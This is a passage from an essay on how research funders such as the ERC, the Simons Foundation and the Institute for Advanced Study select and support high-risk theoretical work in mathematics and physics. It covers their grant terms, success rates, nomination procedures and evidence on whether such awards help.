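Funders often say that they want high-risk, high-gain research, meaning work that is likely to miss its main aim but would be very valuable if it succeeded. The ERC still promises in its 2027 programme to fund "ground-breaking, high-risk, and ambitious frontier research", but none of its questions to reviewers mentions risk. For the regular grants to individual researchers, risk comes up mainly in the instructions for Part II, where applicants have to assess the risks of their project and say how they would reduce them.

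Reviewers can therefore reward a risky project only by calling it ambitious or important. This will often be enough, since famous conjectures are usually famous partly because they are hard. But at step 2, the questions about methods, timescales and resources all favour the safer of two equally ambitious projects.

Taking feasibility out of step 1 may still be better than asking reviewers to reward risk directly. Risk has no value in itself, and a mathematician can easily make a proposal riskier by leaving out the partial results. A funder needs to tolerate risk when the possible gain is large, and the change is one way to do that, because the panel has to judge the idea before it reads about what could go wrong. It is too early to say whether this works. The ERC announced the first Starting Grants under the new procedure only in September 2026, and researchers who tested earlier panels for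 risk aversion studied decisions made under the old rules.

The ERC's payment rules suit theorists better than its questions about timescales do. It pays Advanced Grants as a lump sum for work carried out and reported, whether or not the project succeeds. A mathematician who works on a conjecture for five years and fails to prove it has still earned the money, and she can spend it as she sees fit as long as she carries out the project as agreed. For Starting and Consolidator Grants, the ERC reimburses actual costs, and researchers can ask to move money between budget lines. The ERC doesn't require applicants for any of these grants to include a plan for exploiting their results.

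### How much the applicant's record counts

Excellence is the ERC's only criterion, and it covers both the project and the person. Since the 2024 calls, panels have had to evaluate mainly the project. The ERC also stopped asking panel members for written comments on the applicant at step 1, because these were often generic and sometimes gushing or unreasonably harsh. Members now only rate the applicant on each question. ERC President Maria Leptin says the applicant's merits still matter, especially at step 2, when the proposal goes to outside referees who know the field and the people in it.

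These changes probably affect mathematicians less than other applicants. Three of the five questions at step 1 are still about the person, and if a panel can't tell from five pages whether an approach will lead to a proof, that person's track record is the best remaining evidence.

How strong a record ERC expects depends on the grant. These are the terms for 2027:

| Grant | Who can apply | Maximum, before extras | Record that ERC expects |
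|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | Up to 10 years after the doctorate | €1.5 million over 5 years | Potential for independence, for example one important paper as main author or without the doctoral supervisor |
| Consolidator | 5 to 15 years after the doctorate | €2 million over 5 years | Evidence of independence |
| Advanced | Anyone | €2.5 million over 5 years | Significant achievements, and still active in research |
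| ERC Plus | Anyone | €7 million over 4 to 7 years | Undisputed leadership in the field, compared with others at the same career stage |

The Starting Grant's formal requirement is modest, but so few are awarded that the winners presumably have much more than one good paper. The grants are far larger than NSF's. A full Starting Grant comes to €300,000 a year, compared with the $70,000 a year Williams received. A mathematician doesn't need that much for her own research, so most of the money usually pays for students and postdocs. The grant holder must spend at least half of her working time on the project.

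The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced ERC Plus in May 2025 as part of a campaign to attract researchers to Europe, and ERC ran the first call in 2026. It expects to make about 30 awards a year across all subjects. Applicants have to show that a regular grant could not achieve their aims and submit a vision statement of up to two pages. ERC says the work may be particularly risky, or may open up a new line of research through a series of linked projects.

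Yet ERC also gives past achievements more weight in its boldest grant than in its other grants, so a researcher with a very risky idea and an ordinary record would do better to apply elsewhere. This makes some sense, because a panel has little else to go on when the plan is too uncertain to assess. But it means the grant will mostly go to people who could probably have raised money without it.

A pure mathematician might also struggle to justify asking for €7 million. Her best argument for an ERC Plus grant would be that she needs seven years, which the ERC allows even for projects that cost less than the maximum. No other ERC grant for a single researcher would have covered the seven years Wiles spent on Fermat's Last Theorem, though he would have had to tell the panel about work he was keeping secret.

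### The odds in mathematics and fundamental physics

Success rates have fallen quickly in all three of the regular grants for individual researchers:

| Call | Starting | Consolidator | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 13.6% | 14.3% | 17.5% |
| 2022 | 16.5% | 17.0% | 16.3% |
| 2023 | 16.5% | 16.2% | 16.7% |
| 2024 | 14.3% | 14.5% | 12.2% |
| 2025 | 12.3% | 11.3% | 9.6% |
| 2026 | 8.8% | not yet known | not yet known |

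The latest Starting and Advanced figures include ineligible applications, which makes them slightly lower than on the earlier basis, but this explains only a small part of the fall. The ERC funded 400 Starting Grants in 2023 and 421 in 2026, while applications rose from 2,696 to 4,807.

Applicants' odds are unlikely to improve soon. The ERC received 3,458 applications for its 2026 Advanced Grants and has budgeted for about 294 awards, or 8.5% of applications (ERC, 2026). It plans to award only 373 Starting Grants in 2027, and will also let people apply for longer after their doctorates that year.

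The ERC gives each panel a share of the budget in proportion to what its applicants have requested, to keep success rates similar across panels. Mathematicians therefore don't compete with biologists or engineers for this money, and nobody has to compare proposals from such different fields. A panel also can't get more money for its subject by claiming that its proposals are better than those of other panels.

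In the 2025 Advanced Grants, the ERC funded 124 of 1,341 applications in the physical sciences and engineering, or 9.2%. ERC (2026) lists nine winners in mathematics and twelve in fundamental physics. If both panels had that 9.2% success rate, mathematics received a little under 100 applications and fundamental physics about 130. These are rough estimates, because the ERC balances the money rather than the number of awards, and small numbers vary by chance.

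None of the nine mathematics titles names a theorem the winner will prove. Hugo Duminil-Copin, in Geneva, won with *Statistical Physics through Random Paths and Random Functions*, and Ben Green, in Oxford, with *Additive Combinatorics and Higher-Order Fourier Analysis in Number Theory*. Both titles describe a subject and the tools for studying it. Vincent Pilloni's project in France is on modular forms and modularity, the area that includes the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture. The proposals may well name particular conjectures, but a winner who fails to prove one can still do a lot of good work on the subject in the title.

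The fundamental physics panel covers both theory and experiment, so theorists compete with people who can promise a device. Krisztian Peters, at the German laboratory DESY, won an Advanced Grant for a new type of detector to look for gravitational waves and hypothetical particles called axions. The same panel funded Paolo Creminelli's *Bounding EFTs with Spontaneous Lorentz Breaking*. Effective field theories (EFTs) describe physics at one range of energies without a full account of higher ones, and Creminelli wants to find limits on what such theories can look like in certain settings. At step 2 the panel has to ask both men whether their timescales are adequate. Peters can answer with a schedule for building and testing his detector, but Creminelli can't say when he will find the limits.

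## How the Simons Foundation chose its Investigators by nomination

The Simons Foundation relied on universities to nominate outstanding theorists as Investigators. It did not ask for a project, so it never had to judge whether an Investigator's timescales were adequate. It appointed the first 21 Investigators in 2012 and its most recent class, of 16, in 2023.

### From the university to the foundation

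For the 2023 awards, each university could nominate up to two people in each of mathematics, physics, astrophysics and theoretical computer science, and one physicist who worked on the life sciences, according to *Simons Foundation Investigators Program*, the University of Oxford's copy of the foundation's call. Nominees had to be tenured, in mid-career, and at a university in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom or Ireland. The foundation excluded anyone, such as a department chair, whose administrative duties would leave much less time for research.

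Universities chose their nominees in different ways. Vanderbilt University, in *University-wide limited submission opportunity* (2014), invited researchers to apply with a two-page research plan, a CV and a statement of support from their chair. A university committee then picked the nominees. The foundation later asked universities to keep nominations secret, even from the nominees if possible. UC Santa Cruz, in *Limited Submission* (2021), passed this request on, collected letters from colleagues instead of applications, and took three weeks to choose the nominees. In 2022, the University of New Mexico asked for only 200 words on each candidate, and for longer letters only if a field had too many candidates. The University of Southern California still had nomination places to fill in the same round, so the competition a strong mathematician faced could depend on their university.

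The nomination was short. In its request for nominations for 2015, *Simons Investigators*, the foundation asked for a letter of up to two pages, a CV and a list of publications. Someone other than the nominee had to write the letter, explaining her distinctive contributions with most attention to the past five years and a few important papers. The rules for 2023 were much the same. According to University of Colorado Boulder's *Simons Investigators in Mathematics, Physics, Astrophysics and Computer Science*, the letter could come from a chair, a dean or someone outside the university. The CV now also had to list the students and postdocs the nominee had mentored. A nominator who kept the nomination secret had to assemble all this without asking her.

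Universities had to submit their 2023 nominations by 3 November 2022 and could expect a decision by the end of May. Presumably a panel of theorists compared the nominations, but the foundation did not describe the panel or its methods in its calls. Williams could post NSF's reviews of his failed proposals, but an unsuccessful Simons nominee might never learn of the nomination.

### Five years of money and a review in the fourth

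The foundation appointed Investigators for five years. It could renew an award once, for another five, after evaluating the Investigator's "scientific impact", which its calls did not define. Under the 2015 rules, Investigators sent in a brief report each year on their results, papers and talks. They did not have to state their research plans until the fourth year, when they also had to submit a detailed progress report.

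For years the foundation gave each Investigator $132,000 a year, made up of $100,000 for research, $10,000 for the department, and 20% on top for the university's overheads. It raised the research money to $150,000 for the 2023 class, which brought the total to $192,000 a year, or $960,000 over five years. The new annual total was nearly three times what Williams received each year from NSF.

Investigators could spend this on students, postdocs, visitors, travel and computers. Under the 2015 rules they could also save it, for instance to hold a special year on a subject, costing several hundred thousand dollars. But they could take only one month of summer salary, where NSF typically allows two, and could not buy themselves out of teaching, so the award gave them very little extra time.

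Few people became Simons Investigators. In 2015 the foundation expected to appoint up to three mathematicians, seven physicists and three computer scientists. For 2023 it offered up to four places in mathematics, seven in physics, two in astrophysics and three in computer science, and it filled all 16.

### What counted when there was no project

The foundation said it wanted to support theorists in their most productive years, when they were starting new lines of research, leading their fields and mentoring younger scientists. UC Santa Cruz told its nominators that the foundation judged nominees on their "potential for innovative contributions to science over the coming years". But the nomination letter was mainly about the previous five years, and nobody submitted a plan, so the foundation was predicting nominees' future work from their recent record.

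Its award citations are also mostly about finished work. When the Simons Foundation announced the 2012 class, it praised Manjul Bhargava of Princeton for his results on elliptic curves, the equations at the centre of Wiles's proof. The rank of an elliptic curve measures how plentiful its rational solutions are, and mathematicians conjecture that the average rank is 1/2. Bhargava and his student Shankar had shown that it is less than 1. Before that, nobody had known whether it was finite. The foundation also described his overall goal of counting the basic objects of number theory. That goal could occupy a whole career, and a reviewer could hardly assess its feasibility.

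None of the 13 citations in the Simons Foundation's *2013 Simons Investigators Awardees* names a theorem that the winner was going to prove. One of the citations that comes closest to describing a project is on the foundation's web page *Simons Investigators*, for Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, a 2023 Investigator. After describing his results on algorithms, it lists some questions that still puzzle him, though he doesn't promise to settle any of them. One is whether there is always a fairly short route along the edges of a polytope (a many-dimensional solid with flat faces) from any corner to any other. Another is whether humans or AI will find the answers.

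The foundation wrote these citations for the public after it had made its choices, so they may leave out reasons that mattered. Still, the citations fit what the foundation asked nominators to send.

According to the Simons Foundation's *2026 Fields Medals Awarded to Four of World's Top Mathematicians* (2026), Jacob Tsimerman, a 2023 Investigator, won a Fields Medal in July 2026. Shayan Oveis Gharan, a 2022 Investigator, won the Abacus Medal for mathematical contributions to computer science. These awards suggest that the foundation picked people whom other experts also rated very highly, but not that its money made the difference. Tsimerman's medal citation, for example, singles out his proof of Griffiths' conjecture, which the foundation had already listed among his achievements when it appointed him.

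### What nomination saves and what it hides

Nomination saves a lot of writing. A hundred NSF applicants write up to 1,500 pages of project descriptions, and about three-quarters of them are not funded. A hundred Simons nominations came to at most 200 pages of letters, plus CVs, and the nominees wrote none of it. Rejected nominees also lost nothing, and their universities could nominate them again.

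Nomination would have suited Wiles, too. In 1990 a colleague at Princeton could have nominated him with two pages on his proof of the Iwasawa conjecture, without knowing that he was working on Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles would then have had three years of support before anyone asked about his plans.

But nomination also moves much of the selection into the universities, where outsiders can't see it. The foundation announced its winners but not its nominees, so nobody can work out a success rate like those of NSF and the ERC. Three of the first 21 Investigators were women, according to WIA Report's *Three Women Are Among the Inaugural Class of 21 Simons Investigators* (2012). Without the list of nominees, we can't tell whether universities nominated few women or the foundation chose few of the women they nominated. The foundation later "strongly" encouraged universities to nominate people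 from underrepresented groups, so it may have thought the nominations were at least part of the problem.

If a department has five mathematicians who could win, the limit of two nominees per field excludes at least three of them that year, while a weaker candidate at a smaller university may be nominated unopposed. The limit spreads nominations across universities, but the 2023 awards were still concentrated. Five of that year's 16 Investigators were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), including two of the three computer scientists. MIT could nominate at most nine people, so more than half of its nominees must have won, though it may have had the best candidates.

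A department's politics can easily affect who gets one of the two places. A chair may favour his own subject, reward a colleague who is threatening to leave, or pass over one he has quarrelled with. A department's only topologist may have no colleague who can explain why her papers matter. She can't nominate herself, and if everyone follows the rules she won't know that she has been passed over. But a winner brings the department money and prestige, so it also has a reason to nominate whoever is most likely to win. The balance between these motives probably varies by department, and the universities don't publish their deliberations.

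### A test from biology

The closest thing to a test of such awards comes from the life sciences. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity that funds biomedical researchers, with scientists who relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's funder of medical research. HHMI appoints people for several years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. NIH grants had shorter review cycles and more closely specified aims, and a scientist whose project failed could find it hard to get another grant.

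HHMI chooses people who are already doing exceptionally well, so if they later publish better papers than the average NIH grant holder, the award may not be the reason. The economists therefore compared 73 HHMI investigators, appointed between 1993 and 1995, with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They estimated from each scientist's record how likely HHMI was to appoint them, and gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the appointees. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the time of appointment.

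By the economists' preferred estimates, an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. HHMI investigators also took up new topics more often. They published 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier papers, which the economists took as a sign of greater risk-taking.

The HHMI investigators published 35% more flops but also 39% more papers in total, so their share of flops hardly changed. If HHMI had merely picked people whose work was about to improve, we would expect that share to fall. The result therefore gives some support to the idea that the award changed how they worked.

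This comparison doesn't prove that freedom caused the difference, because the economists could match scientists only on what the records show. HHMI's judges may have noticed promise that had not yet produced papers, in which case some of the 96% reflects good selection. HHMI also gives its investigators a lot of money, so freedom may not explain the whole difference. The prestige of the appointment may have attracted some of the citations by itself (the Matthew effect).

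The study is even weaker evidence about theorists. A biologist who loses her grant may lose her laboratory, so fear of failure can affect everything she does. A tenured mathematician depends much less on grants and already has much of the freedom that HHMI gives. Citations are also a slower and noisier measure in mathematics. And the study tests the terms of an award more than how the funder picks people, so it provides almost no evidence about how nomination compares with application.

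Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for Simons Investigators. The foundation could compare winners with nominees who narrowly missed out, since it knows who they were. But mathematics has only about four winners a year, so the foundation would need many years of awards to detect anything but a very large effect.

### What theorists can apply for now

The Simons Foundation has discontinued the Investigator program. Its page on the program gives neither a date nor a reason. The latest round in the foundation's *Simons Investigators Nomination Procedure* had a November 2022 deadline, and the foundation congratulated the winners on 28 August 2023. Their first five years as Investigators run until the end of 2028.

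The foundation still supports established theorists through three main programs, all of which take applications. The table gives the terms from the latest calls and guidance:

| Program | Who can apply | What applicants send | What it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simons Fellows in Mathematics | Tenured mathematicians in the US and Canada who can take a sabbatical | One application, by 1 October 2026 | Up to half a year's salary and some expenses, at most $162,000 in all |
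| Simons Collaborations | Groups led by a tenured professor in the US or Canada | A letter of intent by 29 October 2026, then a full proposal if invited | Up to $8 million over four years |
| Targeted Grants | Researchers with tenure or on the tenure track, in any country | A letter of intent at any time, then a full proposal if approved | No set amount, for up to five years |

The fellowship's selection method is the closest to that of the old award. In its 2027 call, *Simons Fellows in Mathematics*, the Simons Foundation promises to judge applicants on their accomplishments over the past five years and the potential impact of their work during the leave. It expects to make up to 50 awards, far more than the four Investigator awards a year it gave mathematicians. But the fellowship pays for time and not for students or postdocs, nearly the reverse of the Investigator award, and it covers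 at most half of one year's leave.

The Simons Foundation no longer seems to offer its fellowship in theoretical physics. A 2025 copy of the foundation's *Simons Fellows Program* lists fellowships in both mathematics and theoretical physics, but gives a reopening date only for mathematics. The foundation's current list, *Programs*, includes only the mathematics fellowship of the two.

Collaborations are for groups working on a subject that a recent discovery has opened up. The Simons Foundation's *Simons Collaborations in Mathematics and the Physical Sciences* covers mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science. According to Carleton University's *Simons Foundation*, a guide for its own researchers, applicants need clear goals and "measurable milestones". In an earlier call, copied in UC Santa Cruz's *Two open calls* (2025), the foundation asked for "clearly defined initial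 activities". These are easier for a theorist to provide than milestones, because she can say whom she will hire and which workshop she will hold first.

Targeted Grants look the most promising for a theorist with a risky idea. The foundation intends them for "high-risk theoretical mathematics, physics and computer science projects" (*2025 Targeted Grants to Institutes and Targeted Grants in MPS Announced*, 2025). It considers them case by case and, according to the University of Manitoba's *Targeted Grants in MPS*, recommends no particular sum. Applicants still need a project, because those whose letter succeeds must write a full proposal. They get at least three months to write it, according to *Simons Foundation*, from the Swiss university USI.

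The foundation has also joined the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI in a $15 million commitment to help mathematicians deal with AI. NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026) reports that the foundation will award the money partly through an open call, for workshops and similar events.

The foundation still uses nomination for early-career scientists. World Wide's *Junior Fellows of the Simons Society of Fellows* describes up to three years of support for independent research in New York City, for early-career scientists in any field who have been nominated by someone else. Established theorists can ask the foundation for a semester's leave on the strength of their record, but they now have to propose a project to get several years of support.

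## How the Institute for Advanced Study appoints members and professors

The Institute for Advanced Study will still support a theorist for three years based on a short statement, papers and letters, and it supports a few for life. It invites about 200 members a year, who stay for anything from one term to several years. It also has about 30 permanent professors, according to its *Job Listings*. The professors choose the members. The director and trustees join them in choosing new professors, and the arguments over these appointments can get fierce.

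### Choosing the members

Each of the Institute's four Schools picks its own members. More than 1,500 people apply in an average year and roughly one in eight gets in, though this figure includes historians and social scientists. According to the Institute's *Applying to IAS*, the main test is whether the professors expect the stay to result in "work of significance and originality".

Taken literally, this test requires the professors to predict what a mathematician will achieve in a year, which she can't predict herself. But she doesn't have to name a theorem she plans to prove, and the test seems to have few consequences once she arrives. Carl Kaysen, an economist who directed the Institute from 1966 to 1976, wrote in its *Report of the Director, 1966-1976* (1976) that nobody outside the Institute judged the performance of members or professors.

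For 2025–26, the School of Mathematics offered about 85 places, which Institute for Advanced Study's *Applying for Membership in the School of Mathematics* divides into five kinds:

| Membership | Places | Who can apply | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postdoctoral | About 35 | Up to 5 years after the doctorate | One or two years, with a stipend |
| Joint postdoctoral | About 10 | Postdocs who also apply to Rutgers or Princeton | Two to four years, shared with the other university |
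| Von Neumann Fellowship | About 8 | 5 to 15 years after the doctorate | A grant equivalent to a competitive salary |
| Other mid-career and senior | About 12 | More than 5 years after the doctorate | Usually one year, with limited money |
| Special year | About 20 | Anyone who wants to work on that year's subject | Usually one year, with or without a stipend |

Mathematicians apply through MathJobs, a website for academic posts, and both applications and reference letters are due by 1 December. NSF pays for 16 to 24 of the places. It asks for a detailed project description for its own grants, but here it pays for whole years of research and lets the Institute choose the people.

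The School of Natural Sciences, which covers theoretical physics, has seven professors and about fifty postdocs. Postdocs typically stay for three years, though a few exceptional candidates get five. The School also takes some established scientists on sabbatical. The Institute for Advanced Study's call for 2026–27, *Applying for Membership*, required physicists to send a CV, three recent papers and up to three pages on their current and future research. Postdoctoral applicants also needed three letters of recommendation. The professors look for the ability to do independent research, and members can work on whatever interests them. The research statement therefore helps the professors choose members but doesn't commit the physicist to anything.

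These papers are quick to prepare, and a professor who knows the subject can read a candidate's three papers and judge them for herself. Eight professors can't know all of mathematics, so they probably rely on the letters when a candidate's field is far from their own. Many members work on topics close to a professor's interests. The Institute also takes people in areas that no professor covers, but it doesn't publish how their chances compare.

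Unlike an NSF panel, the professors will spend the year with the people they pick, which gives them an added reason to choose well. Kaysen thought much of the benefit came over lunch, where people could try out ideas too "ill-formed" for a seminar. When he arrived, the cafeteria was so crowded that members had to give up their seats before they had finished talking, and this was one of his reasons for wanting a new building.

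### Flexner's case for leaving scholars alone

Abraham Flexner, the founding director, defended this freedom in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, a 1939 essay in *Harper's Magazine*. He recalls asking George Eastman, who founded Kodak, to name the most useful scientist in the world. Eastman chose Guglielmo Marconi, the radio pioneer. Flexner replied that the real credit belonged to two physicists who had not been looking for anything useful: James Clerk Maxwell, whose theory predicted radio waves, and Heinrich Hertz, who detected them.

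Flexner concluded that institutions should let scholars follow their curiosity. He admitted that this policy would waste some money and give a few harmless cranks the same freedom, and he didn't claim that every scholar's work would justify it. In the Institute for Advanced Study's (2020) summary of his view, scholars who don't pursue useful results are free "to take advantage of surprises".

Flexner's examples are better evidence for research driven by curiosity than for an institute without teaching. Maxwell worked out his theory as a professor at King's College London, and Hertz did his experiments as a professor in Karlsruhe, so both men had students. Flexner also chose cases that had turned out well, as people do when they cite Wiles.

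The Institute succeeded very quickly, but Kaysen credits this to the "tragic turn of history" that allowed Flexner to recruit Albert Einstein, John von Neumann and Hermann Weyl, who had already made their names in Europe. Flexner had shown that he could hire great scholars, which is easier than showing that the Institute helped scholars become great.

### A professorship for life

Mathematicians apply for one of the eight permanent professorships in their field by sending a CV and a cover letter to the address given in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Permanent Faculty*. The Institute's *Faculty Position*, a 2025 advertisement for a professor of social science, invites nominations as well as applications and asks for a distinguished record and "clear potential for continued significant contributions". The Institute wants that potential to last for decades, so the record has to matter even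 more here than it did in the Simons awards.

In Kaysen's time, the Institute asked outside scholars about a candidate, the professors of all the Schools voted, and the director took the name to the trustees, who made the appointment. He had to assure them that the subject was large and important enough to attract good members, and that experts elsewhere thought highly of the candidate. Most trustees weren't academics, so they depended heavily on what he told them.

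Sometimes the Institute could watch a candidate at work before offering a professorship. Stephen Adler and Roger Dashen, two young physicists, came as long-term members in 1966 and became professors in 1969. By then their colleagues had spent three years seeing how they thought, which is much better evidence than a letter. But this approach favours people who have already been members, and it can't help when the Institute wants someone in a subject new to it.

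### The professors who voted against Robert Bellah

Kaysen wanted the Institute to take up social science. By 1973 the new programme had one professor, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, and Kaysen supported appointing Robert Bellah, a sociologist of religion at Berkeley, as its second. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Membership Dispute Divides Institute for Advanced Study*, the professors voted against Bellah twice and urged Kaysen not to send his name to the trustees. Some of them thought his work fell below the Institute's standards. Kaysen sent the name anyway, and the trustees appointed Bellah.

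Edwin Reischauer, one of five outside scholars the Institute asked about Bellah, called him brilliant and said that people in other fields couldn't appreciate his work. He added that Harvard would never let a natural scientist pass judgement on a sociologist. Princeton Comment, a local blog, quotes a *New York Times* obituary in which Bellah's colleagues say that scientists thought religion was not a rigorous enough subject.

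The professors' votes only partly fit this explanation. The Harvard Crimson's *Kaysen Cancels Kennedy School Godkin Series* gives the count as 14 to 6, and later accounts give 13 to 8 with three abstentions, perhaps because there were two votes. According to the later accounts, every mathematician and half of the historians voted against Bellah. Every physicist voted for him, although the Crimson had reported objections from the natural scientists. Bellah was an expert on Japanese culture and described his own work as historical, so the historians were probably better able to judge him than anyone except Geertz, and it is hard to attribute their votes to ignorance of the subject.

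Bellah's supporters weren't neutral either. Reischauer had been at Harvard for much of the time Bellah taught there, and Bellah said he and Geertz both came out of its Social Relations department. If only social scientists had voted, Geertz would have decided almost alone, and he might well have wanted a colleague who thought as he did. But when all the professors vote, a subject that most of them look down on may never get its second professor. Outside letters should help, but somebody has to choose who writes them, and the professors can still vote against the advice.

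Most of the professors called for an outside commission to examine Kaysen's leadership. Bellah turned the post down, for personal reasons according to Kaysen. Kaysen's *Procedures for the Academic Governance of the Institute* (1974) then helped the trustees' governance committee set down formal rules. The conflict was older than Bellah's case. In his final report to the trustees, Kaysen wrote that the procedure for choosing professors was already broken when he arrived in 1966. Disputes over permanent posts had several times led the professors to go directly to the trustees.

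### What Voevodsky did with a permanent post

Vladimir Voevodsky became a professor at the Institute in 2002, the year he won a Fields Medal. He then gradually left the subject for which he had won it. He explained why in the 2014 talk in which he recalled reading Grothendieck's programme.

In 1999 and 2000, while he was still a member, Voevodsky gave lectures at the Institute on some of his earlier work. Pierre Deligne, one of the professors, took notes and checked every step. This led Voevodsky to discover that the proof of a key lemma in one of his papers from the early 1990s was wrong. Groups of mathematicians had studied the paper in seminars since 1993 and used it in their own research, and none of them had noticed the mistake. Voevodsky couldn't save the lemma as stated, but he found a weaker one that was enough for the applications.

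Another error lasted longer. In 1998 Carlos Simpson, a mathematician in France, argued that the main result of a paper by Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov was false. He couldn't say where their proof failed, so it was unclear who had made the mistake. Voevodsky still believed the result until 2013. He concluded that mathematicians rarely check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct.

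He decided that he needed a computer to check his proofs, and that the existing foundations of mathematics were badly suited to this. About seven years passed between his first studies of the subject and the plan he sent to NSF. A funder who wanted results in geometry would have had reason to complain, but the Institute had appointed him for life, so he didn't need anyone's approval.

The Institute deserves only part of the credit. Any leading university would have offered a Fields medallist a tenured chair, and he could have changed subject there too, though he would have had to do some teaching. Deligne also had a permanent post and no classes, and it may have mattered more that this gave him time to check a colleague's lectures line by line.

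Voevodsky's faulty lemma also shows a weakness in how the Institute chooses people. The letters and votes depend on a candidate's reputation, which depends on proofs that few people have checked, at least until mathematicians routinely check them by computer. Voevodsky could repair his lemma, so his reputation was deserved, but a committee that trusted another candidate's unchecked lemma might have appointed someone whose error could not be repaired.

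### Counting the medals

The Institute cites its scholars' prizes as evidence for its methods. Institute for Advanced Study's *Faculty and Members 2025–2026* (2025) counts 37 Nobel laureates, 46 of the 64 Fields medallists and 24 of the 28 Abel Prize winners among its present and past professors and members. Lindauer's *Director of External Relations and Strategic Communications*, a recruiter's advertisement from a few years earlier, says the Institute's 8,000 former scholars "yielded" the laureates of that time.

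The count includes people whom the Institute hired after they had won. John Milnor, for example, won his Fields Medal in 1962 and became a professor there in 1970. The Institute can now also count Jacob Tsimerman, who won his in July 2026 after spending 2025–26 there as a distinguished visiting professor. But he had already finished the proof singled out in his medal citation by 2023.

Selection is a larger problem. Kaysen wrote that every leading mathematician in a position to spend time at the Institute since the 1930s had done so. If this is even roughly true, most Fields medallists would have passed through whether or not it helped their work. If the Institute invited 70% of the mathematicians good enough to win a medal, and all of them accepted, it could claim about 70% of the medals even if the visits had no effect.

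The Nobel figure is harder to interpret because the Institute doesn't say how many laureates it is counting from, or in which subjects. Many Nobel Prizes also go to experimenters, who would have little reason to spend a year somewhere without laboratories.

The stays may still be useful. According to the trustees' 1965 review, members almost unanimously considered their time important and productive, but people who have enjoyed a free year are likely to say so. The Institute, like the Simons Foundation, could learn more by comparing applicants it accepted with those it narrowly rejected. It takes about 35 new postdocs a year in mathematics alone, so a few decades of files might be enough, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

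### Feynman's objection

Some scientists have argued that the Institute does harm. The physicist Richard Feynman had seen it as a student at Princeton University. In his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), he pitied the great minds there, who had no classes to teach and no obligations. He thought that when they had no ideas for a while, they began to feel guilty and then had none at all. They also met no experimenters and had no students to ask them questions. Feynman wanted to teach because on bad days he could at least tell himself he was doing something useful, and because students' questions sometimes led him back to interesting problems.

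After the Second World War, when Richard Feynman was teaching at Cornell and felt burnt out, the Institute offered him a position that he could combine with a post at Princeton University. He thought the offer was absurd. Soon afterwards he saw somebody throw a plate in the cafeteria, worked out for fun how it wobbled, and returned to the problems that led to his Nobel Prize.

In *You and Your Research*, a 1986 talk, Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent much of his career at Bell Labs, claimed that the Institute had ruined more good scientists than any institution had created, judging by their work before and after they arrived. He blamed fame as well as idleness, saying that famous scientists stop working on the small problems that might grow into large ones.

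But Hamming's comparison has the same flaw as the Institute's list of medals. The Institute hires professors after they have done something extraordinary, and hardly anyone does that twice, so their later work would usually look worse wherever they went. Einstein spent his last two decades there on a unified theory of physics that he never found, but he was 54 when he arrived, and nobody elsewhere found one either.

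The Institute's 1965 review gives some support to Feynman's worry. It found that some members felt isolated because they were young, shy or unsure of their English, and that a few got noticeably less out of the year as a result. The reviewers thought the Institute had protected members' independence so carefully that it had neglected their other needs. Kaysen responded with a new dining hall, dinners where professors could meet members from other Schools, and conversation classes.

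This kind of isolation is probably easier to fix than the loss of ideas that Feynman described, and the length of the appointment matters for both. A member who has a bad year goes home and teaches again, while under the rules of Kaysen's time a professor who had run out of ideas could stay until he was 70. Most professors kept their offices and continued working after retiring.

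## What a track record predicts, and whom it shuts out

The Simons Foundation and the Institute both bet that a mathematician who has proved important theorems will prove more. NSF and ERC panels make the same bet on a smaller scale whenever they can't tell from the plan whether it will work. The bet can go wrong if a celebrated mathematician slows down, or if a panel turns away somebody because nothing in her record suggests what she is about to prove.

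### Why past proofs are good evidence

When a mathematician applies for funding, referees have already read her published proofs, and other mathematicians have often tried to use them. These readers miss some errors, as they did with Voevodsky's lemma, but her published theorems have passed some checking, unlike the ones she plans to prove.

In *Prizes and Productivity*, the economists Borjas and Doran (2013) make a similar point about the Fields Medal, which mathematicians award every four years to colleagues under 40 at the start of the year. The medal committee shouldn't consider whether a candidate is working on Hilbert's eighth problem, which concerns prime numbers, because it can't tell in advance whether the proof will be right. In applied economics, by contrast, a good research agenda can lead to interesting papers whatever the results.

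A record is also hard to fake. An applicant can learn to write an attractive plan in a few weeks, but learning to prove hard theorems takes longer. Still, a record helps a funder only if skill lasts and the record reflects skill rather than luck or reputation.

### What Fields medallists did next

Borjas and Doran studied how winning the Fields Medal affects a mathematician's later work. They needed to compare winners with mathematicians who were about as good but hadn't won, and the medal's rules produce many of them. Oded Schramm missed the age limit for the 2002 medals by about three weeks. Harish-Chandra lost in 1958, according to his colleague Robert Langlands, because a forceful committee member took him for a follower of Bourbaki, a French group that tried to derive all of mathematics from general axioms. The member thought one of that year's winners was also a follower and refused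 to have two.

The economists started with 47 medallists and 86 mathematicians who had won at least one of six other major prizes but never the medal. They chose as "contenders" the 43 of those 86 whose early papers had the most citations per year. They then compared each medallist's work before and after the medal, and each contender's work before and after their last chance to win it.

Both groups published three to four papers a year until then. Afterwards the contenders kept publishing at about the same rate, which is some evidence that skill lasts, but the medallists slowed down. After allowing for age and calendar year, the economists estimate that the medal reduced the winners' output by about 1.4 papers a year, or 0.9 in a more cautious version of the analysis, and put the decline at roughly 20%. The medallists' papers also had fewer citations each and were less likely to be among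 the most cited in mathematics.

The medallists had also begun to change subject. Before the medal year, a paper by a medallist or a contender had about a 5% chance of falling outside the author's usual fields and closely related ones. That chance later rose to 10% for contenders and 25% for medallists. A paper in an unfamiliar field took about 0.2 years longer to produce, and the economists calculate that these changes of field explain about half of the decline.

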